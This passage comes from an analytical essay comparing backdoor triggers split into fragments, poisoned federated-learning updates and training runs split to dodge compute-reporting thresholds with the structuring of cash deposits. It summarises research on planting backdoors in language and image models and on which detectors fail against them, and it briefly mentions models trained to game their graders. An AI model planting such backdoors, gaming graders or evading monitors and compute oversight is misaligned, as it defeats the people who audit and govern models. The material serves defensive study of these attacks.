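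They corrected this with negative examples. If a trigger has n fragments and each belongs in its own part of the prompt, the number of incomplete combinations is

2ⁿ − 2

which counts every possible subset of the fragments except the empty set and the full set. Two fragments give two incomplete combinations, six give 62 and ten give 1,022.

Even for two words, negative examples covering both combinations were not enough. The model still gave the false answer on up to 54% of inputs when both words appeared in the same component, an arrangement it had never seen in training. The researchers therefore added three more kinds of negative example, in which both words were present but at least one was in the wrong place. By default, each of the five kinds was as numerous as the examples with the full trigger, so there were five negative examples for every one that taught the attack. Someone who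 could inspect the training data would have many such examples to find, although in this study the attacker controlled the training and could hide the data.

When the attacker economised on poisoned data, single fragments began to work on their own:

- In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the instruction word alone triggered the backdoor on 32.9% of inputs when the examples with the full trigger made up 1% of the training set. At 3%, the figure fell to 3.4%.
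- In the same model at 3%, using half as many negative examples raised the false trigger rate for that word to 35.1%.
- In a model with 30 billion parameters, the message word alone triggered the backdoor on 39.4% of inputs at 1% poisoning. The full trigger worked only 50.8% of the time.

A fragment that activates the backdoor a third of the time is easy to discover by watching the network's answers, even if the word looks ordinary. In the last case, the attacker's backdoor was unreliable and not well hidden.

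Smaller deposits are safer for the depositor, and each extra one requires little more than another trip to the bank. Splitting a trigger into more fragments, however, can give the attacker many more combinations to rule out. The formula counts all possible combinations, but an attacker might not need to train on every one. Huang and colleagues reached success rates close to 100% with as many as four words in two components, but they expected that dividing a prompt into too many components would make it hard to prevent every false activation.

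### Turning each component down

The strength of an image alteration can be adjusted, whereas it is hard to make a word slightly weaker. *A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines several weak alterations, such as a slight warp, faint noise and mild sharpening. This is the closest match to a set of deposits below a reporting threshold. *A4O* notes that a weaker alteration is harder to detect but less effective as a trigger, just as a smaller deposit is less conspicuous but moves less money.

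The combined trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time on three image datasets. On the same networks, any one component alone worked about 20% to 40% of the time, even after training with negative examples that contained a single component. This looks more like partial activation, because a strictly conjunctive trigger would do nothing with one component. Vu and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that the backdoor activates only when all the components are present. Huang and colleagues got much closer to a strictly conjunctive trigger in their best runs.

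The researchers tested the attack against several defences:

| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | An answer that survives blending with other images | Similar entropy for clean and triggered images |
| Neural Cleanse | An unusually small patch that forces one particular answer | No alarm on the two datasets reported |
| TeCo | Answers that hold up unevenly under different kinds of image damage | AUROC of 0.16 to 0.46 |
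| MSPC | An answer that stays the same when pixel values are scaled up | AUROC of 0.48 to 0.74 |
| BTI-DBF | Whatever in the image the network does not need for its normal answer | Attack success cut to between 0.2% and 9% for the basic version |

AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Vu and colleagues count low values as a success for the attack, but a value of 0.16 means TeCo ranked the triggered images as *less* suspicious 84% of the time. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUROC of 0.84. MSPC's best value, 0.74, also shows some ability to detect the trigger.

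Neural Cleanse searches for a patch, and the combined trigger is not a patch. This explains the result more simply than low trigger strength does. A strong warp might evade the method for the same reason.

One of their experiments compared weakened components with the same components at their original strength. It used RNP, a defence that removes suspicious neurons from the network. On a dataset of small photographs, RNP eliminated both backdoors, reducing attack success to below 1%. After the repair, the network with the original components was still right on 94% of clean images, but the one with the weakened components was right on only 37%.

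On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the original components still worked 100% of the time after the repair, compared with 66% for the weakened ones, although the repair left both networks with poor accuracy. Weakening the components therefore made the backdoor harder to remove cleanly on one dataset but easier to suppress on the other. Keeping deposits small, by contrast, reliably avoids the automatic report.

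BTI-DBF did best against the basic version of the attack. It identifies which features of an image the network uses for its normal answer, trains a generator to reproduce whatever else the backdoor responds to, and uses the result to repair the network. Because this method doesn't depend on a particular kind of alteration, it can detect the warp, the noise and the sharpening together, however weak each one is. The repair lowered accuracy from 95% to 79% on the small photographs. It was less successful against a second version of the attack, in which a trained generator produced one of the components. That version still worked 48% of the time on a dataset of faces, though no more than 6.4% of the time on the other two datasets.

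## The view that a trigger is a condition on a combination, not a sum

On the second view, the comparison with structuring fails because each deposit has value on its own, while a trigger's fragments may work only in combination. A depositor who loses five of six $8,000 deposits still has $8,000, but an attacker who gets five of a trigger's six fragments into an input may achieve nothing, just as five correct digits out of six don't open a safe.

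*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, includes this all-or-nothing behaviour in its definition of a multi-trigger attack. A trained network may not follow that definition strictly, and even if it does, its internal scores may still add up like deposits.

### Additivity and interaction

Take an input with no fragments and note the network's score for the target, which is the answer the attacker wants. Let g(S) be the change in that score when the input also contains the fragments in a set S. Then g({1}) is the effect of fragment 1 alone, and g({1,2}) is the effect of fragments 1 and 2 together. The fragments are additive if, for every set S,

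g(S) = Σ g({i})

where the sum runs over the fragments i in S. For two fragments, the interaction is

g({1,2}) − g({1}) − g({2})

and it is zero if they are additive.

In the earlier example of the sad message, each of two words alone moved 0.15 from "sadness" to "joy", and both together moved 0.30, so the interaction was zero. If neither word had moved anything alone and the pair had still moved 0.30, the interaction would have been 0.30. The interaction can also be negative, when the words partly duplicate each other. For example, two words that each move 0.30 alone but only 0.40 together have an interaction of −0.20.

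For deposits, the interaction is always zero.

### Three rules for four fragments

Suppose a trigger has four fragments, and each appears in half of all inputs, independently of the others. This gives 16 equally likely combinations. The network changes its answer to the target if the fragments raise the target's raw score by at least 7. (A raw score is the number a network computes just before it rescales its scores to add up to 1.) Three possible rules are:

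- **Sum then threshold:** each fragment adds 2.
- **All required:** the four fragments together add 8, and any smaller set adds nothing.
- **Parity:** the fragments add 8 if the number present is odd, and nothing if it is even.

| Fragments present | Share of inputs | Sum then threshold | All required | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| 1 | 25% | 2, no | 0, no | 8, yes |
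| 2 | 37.5% | 4, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| 3 | 25% | 6, no | 0, no | 8, yes |
| 4 | 6.25% | 8, yes | 8, yes | 0, no |

Under the first rule, the raw score is additive, but the backdoor activates only when all four fragments are present, because three give 6 and fail while four give 8 and succeed. The all-required rule makes the same decision for all 16 combinations, so nobody could tell the two rules apart from the network's answers. Anyone who could read the raw score could tell them apart with one fragment, because it adds 2 under the first rule and nothing under the all-required rule.

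Under both rules, an input with a given fragment activates the backdoor 12.5% of the time, since the other three must also be present (½ × ½ × ½), and an input without it never does. A defender testing one fragment at a time would notice this difference with enough examples. But real fragments are much rarer. If each appeared in one input in 500, only one in 125 million inputs with a given fragment would also contain the other three, and the defender would probably never see the backdoor activate.

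Under parity, half of all inputs activate the backdoor whether or not a given fragment is present. A defender who only watched ordinary inputs would learn nothing from tests of one, two or even three fragments together, because the fourth still decides the outcome. An experiment would work much better, since adding a single fragment to an otherwise clean input activates the backdoor every time. Parity is therefore a poor choice for an attacker, but it serves here as an extreme case in which statistics on some of the fragments carry no information about whether the backdoor activates.

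The claim that triggers are not additive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it concerns the decision, the raw score or the rescaled score. The decision can require every fragment even when each one adds a fixed amount to the raw score. Suppose that under the first rule the target's raw score starts 7 below that of its only rival. The usual rescaling, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts a lead of x into a score between 0 and 1. As the four fragments arrive one by one, the target's lead goes from −7 to −5, −3, −1 and 1, and its rescaled score goes from 0.001 to 0.007, 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73. The first fragment adds less than 0.01 to the rescaled score, and the fourth adds 0.46. A researcher could therefore correctly report a strong interaction between the fragments after measuring the rescaled score, or no interaction after measuring the raw score.

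### What a part is worth

The bank's own reporting rule adds up deposits and applies a threshold to the total. Four cash deposits of $2,600 by one person on one day total $10,400 and require a report, while any three of them total $7,800 and don't. An all-or-nothing outcome therefore doesn't distinguish triggers from deposits.

Structuring and split triggers differ mainly in whether an incomplete set is useful. Three deposits still leave the customer with $7,800 to spend, whereas three fragments give the attacker a raw score of 6, which changes no answers. A launderer only has to stay below the bank's threshold, but an attacker has to stay below the detector's threshold while exceeding the network's.

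### Training a network to ignore part of a trigger

Huang and colleagues were not the first to see a network respond to only part of a trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The trigger was a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. It produced the attacker's answer on 96% of reviews, but shorter versions often worked too:

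| Sentence added to the review | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger sentence | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

People write sentences like these in ordinary reviews, so users would soon have run into the backdoor. It looks more like a sum with a low threshold than a conjunction, since half the trigger sentence is enough to activate it. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar. They found that attention, the weights that set how much the network draws on each word, was concentrated on the trigger sentence, and that even a shortened version received a lot of attention in total.

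To make the backdoor stricter, they picked three words from the sentence ("friends", "cinema" and "weekend") and trained with negative examples that contained only two of them. They did the same on four other datasets of reviews and social media comments. The average false trigger rate for shortened sentences fell from between 55% and 99%, depending on the dataset, to between 4% and 10%, and the full trigger still worked more than 95% of the time. Four-word versions did about as well.

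The separate results for film reviews are more informative than the averages. Three of the shortened sentences contained one of the chosen words and produced the attacker's answer on 6% to 11% of reviews. The other two contained two of the words and produced it on 8% and 9%. If each word had carried a share of the decision, two should have worked noticeably better than one. Most of these answers were probably ordinary mistakes, since the clean model's error rate was nearly as high. The results are good evidence that the decision had become conjunctive, but they don't show whether the model required all the words or summed their contributions and then applied a threshold, because the study counted only answers.

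The stricter backdoor was also more fragile in one test. People who download a model often train it further on their own clean data. When Yang and colleagues took a model poisoned on business reviews and trained it further on clean film reviews, the three-word trigger's success rate fell to 40%, while a whole-sentence trigger still worked 96% of the time. In two other tests, the three-word trigger worked almost as well after further training as before. Yang and colleagues think a network memorises a fixed sentence more easily than several independent words. They also point out that few of the business reviews were about films.

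### Two ordinary things in one picture

The fragments can also be features the network already recognises. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, trained a face recognition network to identify a picture as person C whenever persons A and B appeared in it together. The network still identified pictures of A or B alone correctly. The attack worked on 86% of test images that combined the two faces. A similar backdoor in a news classifier, which labelled a text "business" when it moved between world news and sport, worked 89% of the time.

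This kind of trigger is even less like a set of deposits. An $8,000 deposit is a small part of the money the depositor wants to move, but a picture of A is evidence for an answer other than C, the one the attacker wants. Alone, the picture presumably leaves C's score unchanged or lowers it.

Lin and colleagues call the result an "XOR-like condition". XOR is parity for two fragments, true when exactly one is present. But for person C the rule is a conjunction, since C's name should appear only when both faces are present.

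The network didn't always learn the intended combination. In one experiment, the researchers joined half a picture of an aeroplane to half a picture of a car and trained a network to classify the result as a bird. This worked 98.4% of the time, but largely because the network reacted to the straight seam between the halves. ABS, a scanner that stimulates neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger, recovered a line that made the network misclassify every image tested.

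The researchers then added training images made from two pictures of the same class, such as two cars, and kept the normal label. These had the seam but not the combination, so they served as negative examples. Training the network to respond to the combination lowered the attack's success rate by almost 18 percentage points, to 80.8%, but it also removed the single feature that a scanner could find. The best trigger that ABS could reconstruct worked on only 22% of images, compared with 24% for a clean network.

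Searching for combinations also takes more work than adding up deposits. Lin and colleagues proposed mixing pairs of test images and looking for pairs of classes whose mixtures the network unexpectedly assigns to a third class. With ten classes, there are 45 pairs, and the method separated six backdoored networks from four clean ones, but it required knowing how the attacker had joined the images. They could not complete the check on the face network, which had 1,283 people and therefore 822,403 pairs and about 351 million groups of three. A bank with 1,283 deposits from one customer needs only 1,282 additions to total them, however the customer divided the money.

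A defender may not have to try every combination. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a detector that uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of the network's internal features occur together. When tested on the same aeroplane-and-car trigger, the detector flagged only the "bird" class.

In another image attack, *SGBA*, He, Shen and colleagues (2021) divided a patch into two separate parts and trained the network not to give the target answer when only one was present. They report average detection rates below 10%, compared with more than 90% for an ordinary patch. But they also added a decoy trigger for scanners to find and kept the network's weights close to those of a clean one, so requiring both parts may explain only part of the difference.

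### Links spread over training examples

An attacker can also divide up what the network learns and leave the input unchanged. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tried this on a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used four similar maths problems, here called A, B, C and D. In some poisoned examples the reasoning switched from A to B, in others from B to C, and in others from C to D. The questions and final answers stayed correct, and no example contained the whole chain. They hoped that a question about A would lead the model all the way to D.

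The model learned the separate links well. With 70 poisoned examples for each, its reasoning about A ended on B in 80% of tests, and its reasoning about B ended on C in 79%. But a question about A led to C only 3% of the time and never led to D. Across the experiments, chains of two links appeared at most 6% of the time and chains of three at most 3%.

The final answer changed even less often than the reasoning. In the same run, the reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 64% of tests, but only 14% of final answers addressed that problem. The best variant reached 19%. The model's output sometimes pointed out the inconsistency and disputed it, but there were only 17 clear cases in 680. More often, the model returned to the original problem when it began its answer.

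The training data probably encouraged both failures. Every poisoned example paired false reasoning with a correct answer, which Foerster and colleagues acknowledge may have taught the model to ignore the reasoning. Each example also switched problems once and then solved the new one in full, so the model was never trained to switch twice. A different design might do better, but in this experiment the pieces worked separately and didn't combine, which cannot happen with deposits in the same account.

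Checking the training examples one at a time did not work well either. The researchers asked another language model to flag inconsistent reasoning, and it flagged 44% of the clean examples and, on one set of problems, 64% of the poisoned ones.

### Harmless data that completes a backdoor

The same definitions apply to training data. S is then a set of datasets, and g(S) is the change in the model's behaviour after training on them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a large interaction between a poisoned dataset and a clean one. They told an eight-billion-parameter language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these alone, never answered in German.

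The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on clean lists alone also produced no German. By the formula for two fragments, the interaction is 72 − 0 − 0, or 72 percentage points. Training on the poisoned lists alone produced at most 4% German answers, even with 20 times as many lists.

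The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples have two features in common, the number task and the name. Training can credit the German to either, and it favours the task because that is the larger feature. An ordinary chat prompt doesn't contain the task, so nothing happens. The clean examples have the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only candidate. A simple statistical model of this gives

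L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(a + qC))

where L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears on prompts with the name, P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and k reflect how strongly training resists crediting the task and the name. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, k = 1,500) and closely matching data, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

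Similar effects appeared in other settings. When a small image classifier was trained with 500 mislabelled digits carrying a white patch, the patch triggered the backdoor on 9.8% of digits from unpoisoned classes. Adding 9,000 clean digits from the poisoned classes raised this to 60.5%. Another experiment trained models on examples of a model gaming its grading, each with a prompt that openly asked for this. Under that prompt, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned after training on these examples alone, compared with 15.7% when the examples made up a fifth of the data.

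These are not split triggers, because the clean examples contain no part of the trigger. They do show that a defender who tests each batch of training data separately can miss a backdoor that only the mixture produces. Money is different, because mixing $5,000 of criminal cash with $100,000 of a shop's takings may hide the criminal cash but doesn't change how much of it there is.

The language experiments tested the effect in only two small models, and one of them learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues also distinguish their result, in which the backdoor hardly existed without the extra data, from earlier work with negative examples, including the studies by Yang's and Huang's teams, where the extra data made an existing backdoor more selective.

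### How strict the condition is in practice

Someone who favours the comparison with structuring can reply that networks don't naturally treat a trigger as a strict combination. The attacker has to train them to do so, and the result may be imperfect. Parts of Yang's and Huang's triggers worked on their own until the researchers added negative examples, and Lin's network relied more on a seam. A network tends to rely on whatever single feature is easiest to learn, and a word can be especially easy. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), which pairs an image pattern with a word in the question, a backdoor that used only the word worked 100% of the time.

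Even a backdoor with an undivided trigger can activate on inputs the attacker did not intend. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. In the experiment on gaming the grader, Clarke and colleagues tried a prompt that resembled the one used in training. It produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the real prompt and 5% for the untrained model.

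This looseness helps a defender, but the effects of fragments don't add up the way deposits do. Yang's full trigger sentence raised the rate of the attacker's answer by 90 percentage points compared with the clean model. The version about friends raised it by 88 points, and the one about last weekend by 86. The full sentence therefore had only slightly more effect than either part, and far less than their sum of 174 points.

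The parts of a strict trigger interact positively in their effect on the decision, while the parts of a loose one like this interact negatively. Both results are consistent with additive raw scores. An activation rate can't exceed 100%, so once one part of a sentence is nearly sufficient, another part can barely raise the rate, however much it adds to the raw score. Testing whether the raw scores are additive would require measurements inside the model.

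## The view that structuring fits model updates and computing power better than triggers

On the third view, structuring is a good model for systems designed to add the pieces together, as a bank does with deposits. A neural network is not guaranteed to add up the pieces of a trigger, but in federated learning, a server adds up the updates that participants send in. Rules on computing power also fit, because a regulator counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the two halves of a training run together contain as many operations as the whole.

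### Updates that a server adds up

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning for data that people may prefer to keep on their phones, such as photos and typed messages. In each round of training, the server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, who each train it further on their own data and send back the result. The server averages these results into a new model.

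McMahan and colleagues gave more weight to participants with more data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a standard set of tests for backdoors in federated learning, give everyone equal weight, because a malicious participant could exaggerate how much data it has. The rule is then

w′ = w + (η/K) Σ Δₖ

where w is the list of the model's current weights, w′ is the new list, K is the number of participants in the round, Δₖ is the change that participant k proposes, and η sets how far the server moves the model in one round.

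Updates are additive in this formula. With ten participants and η = 1, someone who proposes adding 0.5 to a weight raises it by 0.05, whatever the others propose. An update is therefore much more like a deposit than a trigger fragment is. But only the weights add up this way, so doubling a change in them may not double its effect on the network's answers.

### A limit on the size of each update

Averaging dilutes an attacker's update, so the simplest attack makes the update very large. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, considered a server that ignores any update above a size M. Since an attacker who knows M can stay below it, they tested the equivalent rule, in which the server shrinks every oversized update to M:

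Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖/M)

Here ‖Δₖ‖ is the size of the update, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The limit resembles a reporting threshold, except that a bank accepts a large deposit in full and files a form.

Suppose ten participants take part, η = 1, M = 1, the honest updates roughly cancel out, and a backdoor requires moving the model by 0.4 in a particular direction. One attacker would need an update of size 4, which the server would cut to 1, moving the model by only 0.1. Four attackers who each send an update of size 1 in that direction would move it by 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, and none would exceed the limit. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that several attackers in the same round divide the update evenly. A single attacker could also spread the update over several rounds, as a depositor spreads cash over several days, but honest updates between those rounds might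 partly reverse the change.

Updates are harder to combine than cash deposits, which always add up, because updates have a direction. If the four updates were at right angles to one another, their sum would have a size of √4 = 2 and move the model by 0.2. Two opposite updates would cancel out.

Sun and colleagues tested the limit on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, but a limit of 5 did not. The limit of 3 caused almost no loss of accuracy. The server therefore had to set the limit close to the size of an ordinary update.

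Later results look even more like structuring. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests on small photographs, all the attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round. A limit on update size cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to 0.0%. In another test, attackers sent updates of ordinary size whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, and the limit reduced the rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%. On handwritten characters, the limit did not reduce the success of the repeated attack.

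### Looking for participants who act alike

A bank can catch smurfing by linking accounts that serve the same purpose. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence that applies a similar idea to participants in federated learning. They first showed how much a second malicious identity can matter. Ten honest participants each held images of one digit, and a malicious participant held 1s labelled as 7s. The trained model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two malicious participants, the figure rose to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the one honest participant who had 1s.

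FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over all the rounds so far, giving a history Hᵢ. It then compares every pair of histories:

sᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖)

This similarity is 1 if two histories point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores size, so shrinking the updates doesn't hide a resemblance. Each participant starts with a weight of 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else. Two attackers with a similarity of 0.95 each get 0.05, and an honest participant whose closest match is 0.10 gets 0.90. FoolsGold rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and then pushes them towards 0 or 1, which in this example reduces the attackers' weights to 0. A further correction protects honest participants who resemble an attacker.

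The method doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are, and extra identities provide more evidence for detecting them. It stopped an attack by 990 malicious identities against ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker because it relies on similarities between attackers.

Attackers who know how FoolsGold works can also try to look different from one another. But Fung and colleagues calculated that, to stay below a very low level of similarity, attackers would need at least ten identities for every honest participant whose data contradicted the attackers' data. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks involving several participants, that some attacks shrink each update while keeping the sum the same. They found that researchers had hardly tested checks on the sum against such attacks.

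Honest participants can also resemble each other, which is another weakness. Fung and colleagues kept attack success below 1% even when participants' data overlapped, but Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) found in *FedSurrogate* that attack success under FoolsGold ranged from 0.2% on handwritten digits to 98% on pictures of clothing. On the clothing pictures, FoolsGold identified only about a third of the malicious participants and wrongly flagged 27% of the honest ones.

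### How current defences perform

Three recent studies tested defences on the same set of small photographs, and each attacker used a complete trigger. Abacha and colleagues had 20 participants, who all took part in every round. Lian and colleagues and Dao and colleagues each had 100, and the server picked ten at random for each round. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | 4 of 20 malicious (Abacha) | 4 of 100 malicious (Lian) | 10 of 100 malicious (Dao) |
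|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | not given | 58.2% |
| Size limit | not tested | 71.5%, with added noise | 48.9% |
| FoolsGold | 70.4% | not tested | 86.5% |
| FLAME | 1.9% | 27.7% | 84.2% |
| Multi-Krum | not tested | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6% | not tested | not tested |

FLAME groups similar updates, discards the outliers, limits the size of the rest and adds noise. Its results range from excellent to worse than no defence. In Dao's test, only 4% of the updates it flagged were malicious, so its filtering probably increased the attackers' share of the average. FoolsGold also did worse than no defence in that test, where an average of only one attacker took part in each round, so it may have had few matching malicious updates to find.

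Multi-Krum discards the updates furthest from the others. It did well in both studies that tested it, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

False alarms are a problem even when a defence stops the attack. In Abacha's tests, FLAME flagged about 32% of honest participants, and the model's accuracy on clean photographs fell to 83%, compared with 90% without a defence. Abacha and colleagues designed FedSurrogate to avoid this. It finds the few layers of the network where participants' updates disagree most and groups participants using only those layers. It then checks for attackers in the largest group and honest participants outside it. The server replaces the suspect layers of each remaining outlier with those of a similar trusted participant. Across four datasets, FedSurrogate kept attack success at 2.1%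 or less and flagged between 1% and 9% of honest participants.

FedSurrogate assumes that most participants are honest, because it starts by trusting the largest group. FoolsGold can work with a malicious majority but needs the honest participants to differ from one another. An attacker who knows which assumption a server relies on can target it. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) makes this argument against defences that use only one kind of evidence, and proposes combining an update's structure and spectrum with the participant's history.

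Checks on updates also miss attacks that barely depend on poisoned updates. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that tunes its trigger to the model. On the photographs, it succeeded 100% of the time against every defence except one, which reduced the rate to 61%. IBA's trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before any participant sent a poisoned update, so removing all the poisoned updates would not have stopped it.

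### Training runs split to stay below a threshold

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 50 billion weights therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose developers must report any training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could train the model on 10 trillion tokens, save it, and continue training it in three more runs of the same size. Each run stays below the threshold, but the four together use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

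Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring. A developer could split a training run into parts and run them one after another, or run them at the same time with different cloud providers and regularly combine the results, much as in federated learning. A developer could also disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. Disguise can add activity to a workload but can't reduce the number of operations that training needs.

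Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could probably detect all three, on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can support the training of the most advanced models.
- Providers can record the hardware, running time and network traffic of each workload without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body.
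- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The last assumption matters because anyone patient enough could train slowly and avoid attention. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, for example, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. Seferis and Fist consider that delay safe enough, since other developers would be far ahead by then.

The first of their method's two steps classifies each workload by its number of operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A workload that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for operations is deliberately low in this step. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ for a legal threshold of 10²⁶, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. If the legal threshold were 10²⁵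 and the ratio stayed the same, a developer would have to split a run that reaches the legal threshold into more than 100 parts to keep each one below the lower threshold.

The second step adds up one customer's potential training workloads over every possible period, including those that run one after another and those that run in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the total number of operations or the overall speed is too high, the customer faces an inspection. In the example, this step would add up the four runs as a bank adds up a day's deposits, and the developer would be inspected.

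Seferis and Fist work through scenarios to support the method but don't field-test it. They prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and they expect few false alarms to matter because so few companies can afford training on this scale. They note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent the training of the most advanced models, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

The method would fail if a developer could train the parallel parts of a run almost independently and combine them only at the end, because there would be little traffic to find. In experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss, four servers trained models with up to a billion weights while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a lot of traffic for a much larger model, and that the exchanges would occur at regular intervals.

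Training of this kind has since become more practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that such methods increase the risk of compute structuring and make training harder to detect.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) analyses a more extreme case, in which a well-funded developer trains a model like Llama 3.1-405B over 100-megabit consumer internet connections. Each site has at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 18 hours to send. The developer would therefore have to exchange data rarely or compress it heavily, which would leave less traffic to notice. Sites this small might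 not need a large cloud provider, and then the assumption of fewer than ten providers would no longer help.

### Identity, records and a meaningful total

Even where the pieces add up by design, someone has to know which ones belong together. Federated learning can deliberately make this difficult. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't require the source of an update, so participants could send theirs through an anonymity network such as Tor. That protects honest participants, but it also prevents FoolsGold from linking updates to a participant and building up a history. The method for detecting compute structuring adds up workloads under one customer identifier, so if four companies with the same hidden owner each ran 3 × 10²⁴ operations, none would exceed the threshold.

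Detection also requires someone who can see all the pieces. Many federated systems can use secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server sees only their sum. The server is then like a bank that doesn't check identities. FoolsGold and most other defences that filter updates can't work under these conditions. Cloud providers have the reverse problem, since each sees its own customers' workloads but not those at other providers. Seferis and Fist say that providers only partly share this information, and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate. A developer that trains in its own data centre may have no provider to report it.

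The total must also measure something that matters. A federated server always has the sum of the updates, because it needs the sum to make the next model. But the sum shows how far the model has moved, and honest training moves it too. A shift of 0.4 might come from a backdoor or an ordinary improvement. Similarly, auditing a whole chatbot conversation can catch harm that turn-by-turn checks miss, but the auditor still has to judge what the messages mean together.

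Operations are a better unit, though still less reliable than dollars. A university that trains four unrelated models, one after another, at 3 × 10²⁴ operations each has the same total as the developer in the example, but no model above the threshold. The second step of the detection method doesn't check whether each run continues the one before, so it would flag both the university and the developer. An inspector would have to find out whether the university had passed a partly trained model from one run to the next.

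The total's significance also changes over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ next year, so a developer who waited could stay below a threshold of 10²⁵ without splitting anything. Inflation, by contrast, brings more transactions above the $10,000 reporting threshold.

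## Do fragments add up inside the network?

A very large number of tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a score. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained this with a linear score, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If someone changes each of n pixels by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

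ε × m × n

If the average weight is 0.5, changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 raises the score by 50. No pixel looks altered, just as no deposit in a structured series looks large. Goodfellow and his colleagues used this argument to explain why ordinary networks, without backdoors, misclassify slightly altered images. A whole network does not compute a linear score, because its layers apply nonlinear functions, so only experiments can show whether a trigger's fragments add up in the same way.

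### Tracing a three-word trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a trigger through Gaperon-8B, a language model with eight billion weights whose developers planted a harmless backdoor for research. When three specific Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French. The model reads the three words as nine tokens, three per word. These words and tokens can serve as fragments, although nobody split the trigger to evade a detector.

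The model's design includes a lot of addition. Each of its 32 layers has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running list of 4,096 numbers for each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear step turns the list at the final position into raw scores for the next token. But a head's output can depend on several tokens at once, so this design doesn't guarantee that the effects of fragments add up.

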